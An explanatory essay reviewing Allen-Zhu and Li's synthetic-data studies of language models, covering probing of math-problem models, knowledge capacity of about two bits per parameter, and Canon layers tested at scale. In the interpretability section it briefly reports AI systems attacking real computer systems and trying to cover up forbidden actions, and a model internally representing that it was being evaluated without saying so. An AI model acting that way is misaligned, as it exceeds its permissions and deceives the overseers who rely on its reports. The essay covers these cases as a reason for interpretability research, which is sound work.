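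Davis objects that they have mistaken the task. Training teaches the model to predict the next token, not to solve the problem, and knowing the dependencies probably helps it predict. iGSM's rules support him. No quantity may depend on itself, even indirectly, so if an earlier sentence makes backpacks depend on film studios, the model can rule out backpacks when predicting the rest of a sentence that defines film studios. When the question comes last, any dependency might also turn out to matter for the solution. Question order can't be the whole explanation, because the probe still recognized 98.4% of these dependencies when the question came first. Even so, there is little reason to think that the skill goes beyond what helps the model predict its training text.

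### From readable to used

The standard objection to probing is that a model can contain information that doesn't affect what the model does. For example, its internal state at the end of a math problem might reveal the problem's length, even though the solution doesn't depend on the length.

Most of the controls in Part 2.1 address a different concern, that the probe itself has learned to solve the task. Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept the probe's trainable part small and tested the probe on solution patterns that neither it nor the model had trained on. They also probed a model with random weights. This comparison matters most because they trained the probes for 100,000 steps, as many as they used to pretrain the model on medium problems. These controls do not show that the model uses the information the probe reads.

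The model's mistakes are better evidence. It rarely writes unnecessary steps, so the researchers made them more common by replacing the questions with new ones about the same problems. They then checked 332 unnecessary quantities that the model had calculated in one set of correct solutions to medium problems. Before the first written step, the probe had already classified 227 of them as necessary, although it classified 93.4% of quantities correctly overall. On one set of hard problems, it had classified 1,018 of 1,280 unnecessary quantities as necessary.

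They also looked at the first wrong quantity in failed solutions. Depending on the difficulty, the probe had wrongly marked it as necessary and ready in 48% to 59% of cases, compared with an error rate of one or two per cent across all quantities. The researchers write that the model's errors "mainly stem" from such misjudgements, which overstates a share of about half. Davis adds that finding the stage where an error arises does not explain the error.

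The overlap between the model's mistakes and the probe's is some evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads, but a confusing problem could also cause errors in each separately. The probe also predicts particular mistakes poorly. Its error rate of 6.6% means about one wrong classification in a problem with 15 quantities, whereas the model's correct solutions to those problems contained only 0.09 unnecessary quantities on average.

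A more direct test would be to alter the internal state so that it marks a necessary quantity as unnecessary, and see whether the model leaves that quantity out. Part 2.1 reports no such intervention. The uniform-attention model in Part 1 comes closest, because it removes a suspected mechanism and measures the effect. That mechanism was not essential for encoding the parse.

### Comparison with research on finished models

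Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of a neural network carry out which computations, often in finished models. One of their best-known discoveries is the induction head, an attention component that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and A appears again, the induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. Allen-Zhu and Li present their grammar experiments as a step beyond such simple operations. According to the project's website, probing commercial models usually reveals only token-level behaviour of this kind.

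That claim no longer holds. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Before the model answered Austin, internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to a concept) for Texas were active. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found that when the model wrote rhyming verse, features for possible rhyme words were active before it began the line. When they suppressed the planned word, the model wrote a different line. These experiments changed the internal state and observed the result, which Part 2.1 did not do.

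Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens", a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In their tests, it recovered the intermediate variables in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions, though they present the result as preliminary.

Some tools do not require researchers to decide in advance what to look for, whereas an ordinary probe can find only the property it was trained to find. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented that it was being evaluated but did not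 write this in its output.

The drawback is that nobody knows the right answers to check the descriptions against. Training rewards a description for allowing an accurate reconstruction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it does not explicitly reward being faithful or understandable. They had to check their findings against other methods. For a model trained on iGSM, by contrast, the problem generator determines which quantities are necessary and what each one equals, so researchers could run the new tools on such a model and count how many descriptions are true.

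A good result in a small model might not carry over to large ones, because a model trained on one narrow task may keep its concepts unusually separate. Many researchers think large models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons, which is called superposition. A model that has learned only one grammar has plenty of neurons to represent its concepts separately. Superposition also complicates research on finished models, since a mechanism that looks simple on a narrow set of inputs may do something else on others. The researcher who trained a small model can at least examine it on everything it was trained to do.

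Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes the premise, arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons have an intelligible job. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron responses have one main job and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The essay calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. If the hypothesis is right, small models are more representative than critics fear, but researchers also need them less because they can study large models directly.

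Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues announced in December 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

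One reason Lindsey gives is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so its written reasoning may reveal less. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what was happening inside a particular model when it acted, which researchers can't learn from a small model trained on grammars or backpacks. Investigators would still need controlled training runs to confirm which part of the training produced the behaviour.

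## Whether findings from small models hold for large ones

Controlled training runs are practical mainly because the models are small. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu estimates that training one model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens costs about $100,000, and few researchers could afford to repeat that for every factor they want to vary. The series therefore relies on the assumption that findings from small models and synthetic data also hold for larger models trained on natural text.

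### What the series means by a law

A universal law here means a regularity that persists when researchers change the model's size, training settings and architecture, whether or not anyone can explain it.

The laws Allen-Zhu is looking for would be like Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets, Johannes Kepler worked out from those records that planets move in ellipses and that simple rules govern their speed, and Isaac Newton later derived Kepler's laws from gravity. Benchmark scores for finished models resemble Brahe's records, and a mathematical proof of what training produces would correspond to Newton's work. Unlike Kepler, Allen-Zhu can test his laws with controlled experiments.

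Theorists have shown that larger networks can memorize more data and fit more complicated functions, but Allen-Zhu and Li object in Part 3.3 that these results often ignore large constant factors and so differ greatly from practice. Other researchers fit scaling laws like OpenAI's, which predict a model's average error on text and help in planning a training run. In Part 3.3, Allen-Zhu and Li try to measure a single ability, storing facts, equally precisely.

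### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li again used invented biographies, this time of up to 10 million people, and calculated how much information the facts contain. A fact with two equally likely values holds one bit, and a fact with four holds two. For a model that has learned everything, the number of bits per parameter is

N × [log₂(N₀/N) + log₂ S₀] / P

where N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, and P the number of parameters. One person's attributes come to about 47.6 bits. With 10 million people, each name adds log₂ 16, or 4 bits, so the whole collection holds about 516 million bits. If a model has learned the facts imperfectly, the researchers subtract bits according to its errors on the names and attributes.

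Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, showing them each fact 1,000 times. At every size, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models that had to store no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned almost everything, which implies that about 290 million parameters would be enough to store the facts about 10 million invented people. The Llama and Mistral designs gave much the same result, as did a Transformer without MLP layers, which process each token separately and which many researchers had thought necessary for storing facts.

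The figure of two bits assumes favourable conditions.

| Change in conditions | Effect on stored knowledge |
|---|---|
| Each fact appears 100 times, not 1,000 | Falls to about 1 bit per parameter |
| Parameters rounded to 8 bits after training | Hardly changes |
| Parameters rounded to 4 bits after training | Falls to about 0.7 bits per parameter |
| Seven junk tokens for each useful one, with 100 appearances per fact | Falls to about a twentieth of the amount without junk |

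Architecture also matters more when facts are rarer. When each fact appeared 100 times in training, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as the Llama design, and Allen-Zhu found in Part 4.1 that linear models stored about 40% more than Transformers. The law therefore gives the maximum that many designs reach with enough training, but is little help in predicting how quickly they approach it. Allen-Zhu and Li use the law to predict that a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, more than their estimate for English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. That model would be 14 times the size of the largest they tested, and it could reach this capacity only if its training text repeated each fact often enough.

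Morris and colleagues, in *How much can language models memorize?*, later trained hundreds of Transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, which is higher than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate. The two estimates are compatible because Morris and colleagues measured total memorization in a setting where the model could not generalize, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts and gave no credit for learning the sentences around them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual knowledge to estimate the size of closed models, bases a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter on these estimates. They are good evidence that capacity grows in proportion to size, but weaker evidence for the "exact constant" that Allen-Zhu and Li had hoped to find, because the constant depends on what researchers count.

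### Noisy comparisons and Canon layers

Fact storage is easy to study in small models because they do it well. Comparing architectures is harder, and in Part 4.1 Allen-Zhu argues that the usual method is unreliable. University researchers typically train models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, which he calls academic scale. At this scale, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the data, can change benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points, while competing designs often differ by only 1 or 2. On one test that requires models to write answers, scores varied by 9 points between seeds.

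Allen-Zhu's alternative is the synthetic playground, whose models have at most about 100 million parameters. The differences there are often large, such as 90% against 5%. The main result from the playground is the Canon layer, which addresses a weakness in how Transformers use neighbouring words.

Suppose a text mentions "Anya Forger", and "Anya" appears again later. To predict "Forger", the model has to connect it with the first "Anya", but at that point in the text it could not yet see the word that followed. One attention layer therefore copies information about "Anya" to the position of "Forger", and a later layer searches for "Anya" and finds it there. Allen-Zhu compares using attention, which can search the entire text, for such a short trip to shooting a bird with a cannon. A Canon layer makes the trip directly:

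h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀ ⊙ hₜ + w₁ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + w₂ ⊙ hₜ₋₂ + w₃ ⊙ hₜ₋₃

Here hₜ is the list of numbers that represents token t, each w is a list of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. Each token thus receives a weighted mixture of itself and the three tokens before it, which engineers call a short convolution. Allen-Zhu inserts Canon layers at up to four points in every model layer: before attention, inside attention, before the MLP, and inside the MLP.

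In one version of Depo, the task of following a chain of links, an ordinary Transformer scored close to zero on four-step questions, while one with Canon layers correctly answered more than half of the eight-step questions. Avoiding one round of copying cannot explain such a large gain, and putting Canon layers only at the start of the model produced a small part of it. Allen-Zhu argues that models learn short chains before long ones, and that Canon layers speed this up by helping training adjust how the model represents earlier tokens.

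Canon layers also helped linear models. The simplest of these, gated linear attention (GLA), lets its old memory fade and adds each new item. Gated DeltaNet first checks what its memory already returns for an item and writes only the correction. In the playground, GLA with Canon layers matched Gated DeltaNet. But linear models with Canon layers could follow chains only a quarter to half as long as Transformers.

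When Allen-Zhu moved to natural text at academic scale, the benefit for ordinary Transformers could no longer be distinguished from noise. The synthetic experiments may have been misleading, or the experiment on natural text may have been too weak to detect a real effect.

### The 64 larger models

Part 4.2 was designed to test whether findings from small models hold for larger ones. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, or 2 trillion for some of the smallest. Sixteen were Transformers, and the other 48 were linear models based on Mamba2 or improved versions of GLA and Gated DeltaNet. The training data came from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, a collection of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Models with and without Canon layers saw the same data in the same order, and Allen-Zhu trained every configuration at its two or three best learning rates,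 so that a badly tuned baseline would not make Canon layers look better than they are.

The baseline seems to have been strong. Allen-Zhu's ordinary 8-billion-parameter Transformer averaged about 62.6 across ten benchmarks, compared with the 60.1 that Nvidia reported for a similar model trained on the same number of tokens from the same data.

Canon layers improved the Transformers at every size. At 8 billion parameters, they raised the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving, from 60.6% to 62.4%. The model with Canon layers matched the final score of the model without them using about 30% fewer training tokens. Across the three model sizes trained on 1 trillion tokens, the reduction ranged from 25% to 32%.

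A gain of under two points would mean little at academic scale, and Allen-Zhu did not repeat the large runs with different seeds. The consistency of the gain is more persuasive than its size, because in all eight pairs of Transformers that differed only in the Canon recipe, the Canon model had the higher average over 13 benchmarks. If each comparison were a coin toss, the Canon model would win all eight once in 256 times, though the pairs are not fully independent. The recipe also reduces the model's explicit encoding of word positions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the Canon layers.

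GLA caught up with Gated DeltaNet, as it had in the playground. Without the extra Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet led at every size, by up to 1.1 points on the 13-benchmark average. With them, the two were within 0.3 points of each other, and their training errors were almost the same. Gated DeltaNet still led by a point on MMLU at 8 billion parameters, however. Allen-Zhu suggests that Gated DeltaNet's more complicated memory may mostly do what a Canon layer does, which is to make neighbouring tokens available.

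Linear models with Canon layers beat Transformers on average across the standard benchmarks, but they did worse on the birth-year test once Allen-Zhu mixed unrelated Wikipedia text into the passage. With 500 tokens of added text, the linear models answered 72% to 98% of questions correctly, while the Transformers answered at least 99.5% correctly. With 2,000 tokens, the best 8-billion-parameter linear model scored 68%, and both Transformers of that size scored above 97%.

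On the two-step version, only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers clearly beat guessing, scoring about 50% against 33.3%, and they lost most of that advantage when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of other text. All 64 models are base models far smaller than current frontier systems, so their failure doesn't show what the best AI can do now.

### Which results were predictions

Allen-Zhu concludes that results from the playground predicted the architectural differences that appeared at scale. Some of these predictions are more credible than others because the papers went through several versions.

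| Playground finding | Public before the large-scale results? | Outcome in the large runs |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve Transformers | Yes, in May 2025 | Confirmed in all eight pairs |
| GLA with Canon layers matches Gated DeltaNet | Not clear | Confirmed on the benchmark average |
| Linear models retrieve information less reliably | Yes, for GLA and Mamba2 | Confirmed |
| Linear models learn multi-step lookups more slowly | Yes, for GLA and Mamba2 | Not tested, because nearly every model failed |

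The first prediction is the best case. Allen-Zhu posted Part 4.1 on May 2, 2025, and released the 16 large Transformers on July 23. He does not say when the large runs started, but he had time to do them between those dates, since one of the biggest takes about three days on 512 chips. The prediction also went against the available evidence, because the academic-scale experiment had found no clear benefit. However, it concerned only the direction of the effect, and nothing in the playground results indicated a saving of 30%.

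It is less clear that the Gated DeltaNet result was a prediction. According to a note in the NeurIPS 2025 version of Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu added the synthetic experiments on Gated DeltaNet in version 2.0, after the version that reviewers assessed. The NeurIPS paper already mentions preliminary findings from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the synthetic result may have come first, but the published record does not establish this.

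The playground's retrieval result was public early, but there was already reason to expect it. Other researchers had proved that models with a fixed-size memory are limited in what they can copy, and had found retrieval weaknesses in an 8-billion-parameter Mamba2 trained on more than three times as much text.

At least one lesson from the synthetic playground did not hold in the large runs. In Part 4.1, Allen-Zhu writes that adding Canon layers to linear models "never hurts". But in the large runs, the smallest Mamba2 with Canon layers stayed 2 to 3 MMLU points below the version without them throughout the second half of training, which Allen-Zhu acknowledges is a genuine regression. Its average over the 13 benchmarks did not change. The failure is small, but he omits it from his table comparing the playground with the large runs.

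Allen-Zhu designed the synthetic playground, tuned the large models, chose the tests and judged whether the small and large results agreed. Before the 64 final runs, which took 1.2 million GPU-hours, he used nearly as many, about a million, to develop the improved linear models and make their comparison fair. This made the comparison better controlled, but it was not a blind test. The code, training recipes, results and trained Transformers are public, so others can check much of the work, but they would have to retrain the linear models to examine them.

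A more basic problem with the multi-step prediction is that the playground and the large runs test different kinds of learning. In the playground, models practise following chains throughout training and are then tested on new ones. This measures how readily an architecture learns a skill from plentiful examples. Web text has few such examples, so the large runs measure what a model picks up incidentally. An architecture that learns the skill more readily in the playground could therefore have no advantage when trained on web text.

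Allen-Zhu accepts the difference and uses it to argue for the playground. He had planned to treat training on natural text as the ground truth, but came to think that the playground was more sensitive, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run. For example, the benefit of Canon layers was not visible in natural-text training at 100 billion tokens but became visible at a trillion. The larger runs also used better data, so he can't tell which change mattered. But if the natural-text experiment is blamed whenever a predicted difference doesn't appear, no result could count against the playground. One success does not justify assuming that the other predicted differences will also appear with enough training.

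Researchers could test the multi-step prediction directly by mixing a modest number of two-step questions into ordinary web text, training Transformers and linear models on the mixture, and checking whether the Transformers learn to answer the questions sooner. Allen-Zhu recommends adding such examples early in pretraining, but the 64 runs do not include this comparison.

### Evidence from other developers

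Some evidence from outside the series supports Part 3.1's finding that varied wording makes facts usable. Nemotron-CC uses language models to rewrite web pages, which Allen-Zhu regards as a large-scale application of that finding. In Nvidia's own comparison, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC averaged 60.1 on ten benchmarks, against 57.0 for DCLM and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu, two collections that are heavily filtered but not rewritten. This result is consistent with Part 3.1, but Nemotron-CC also has its own quality filter, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from rewriting.

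The popularity of Nemotron-CC is even weaker evidence. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes Ouro, a family of models whose first stage of training drew 73% of its data from Nemotron-CC. The developers chose it because they wanted more than 2 trillion tokens and considered many other open collections too small.

According to Allen-Zhu, two much larger open models released since Part 4.1 also use short convolutions. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion parameters, and Marin has 535 billion. Both apply convolutions within attention and to the outputs of the attention and MLP components, which is close to the Canon design but not identical. This suggests that mixing neighbouring tokens remains useful in models far larger than the 64 models. Their developers may not have got the idea from the playground, because Mamba and Primer, an earlier Transformer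 variant, already used short convolutions.

Some researchers pretrain a model on synthetic data and then on natural text, to test whether the synthetic data helps it learn natural text faster. The claim for the playground is instead that the architecture that does better on synthetic tasks should also do better when both candidates train on natural text from the start. Synthetic data could be useful for preparing a model without being useful for comparing architectures, or the reverse.
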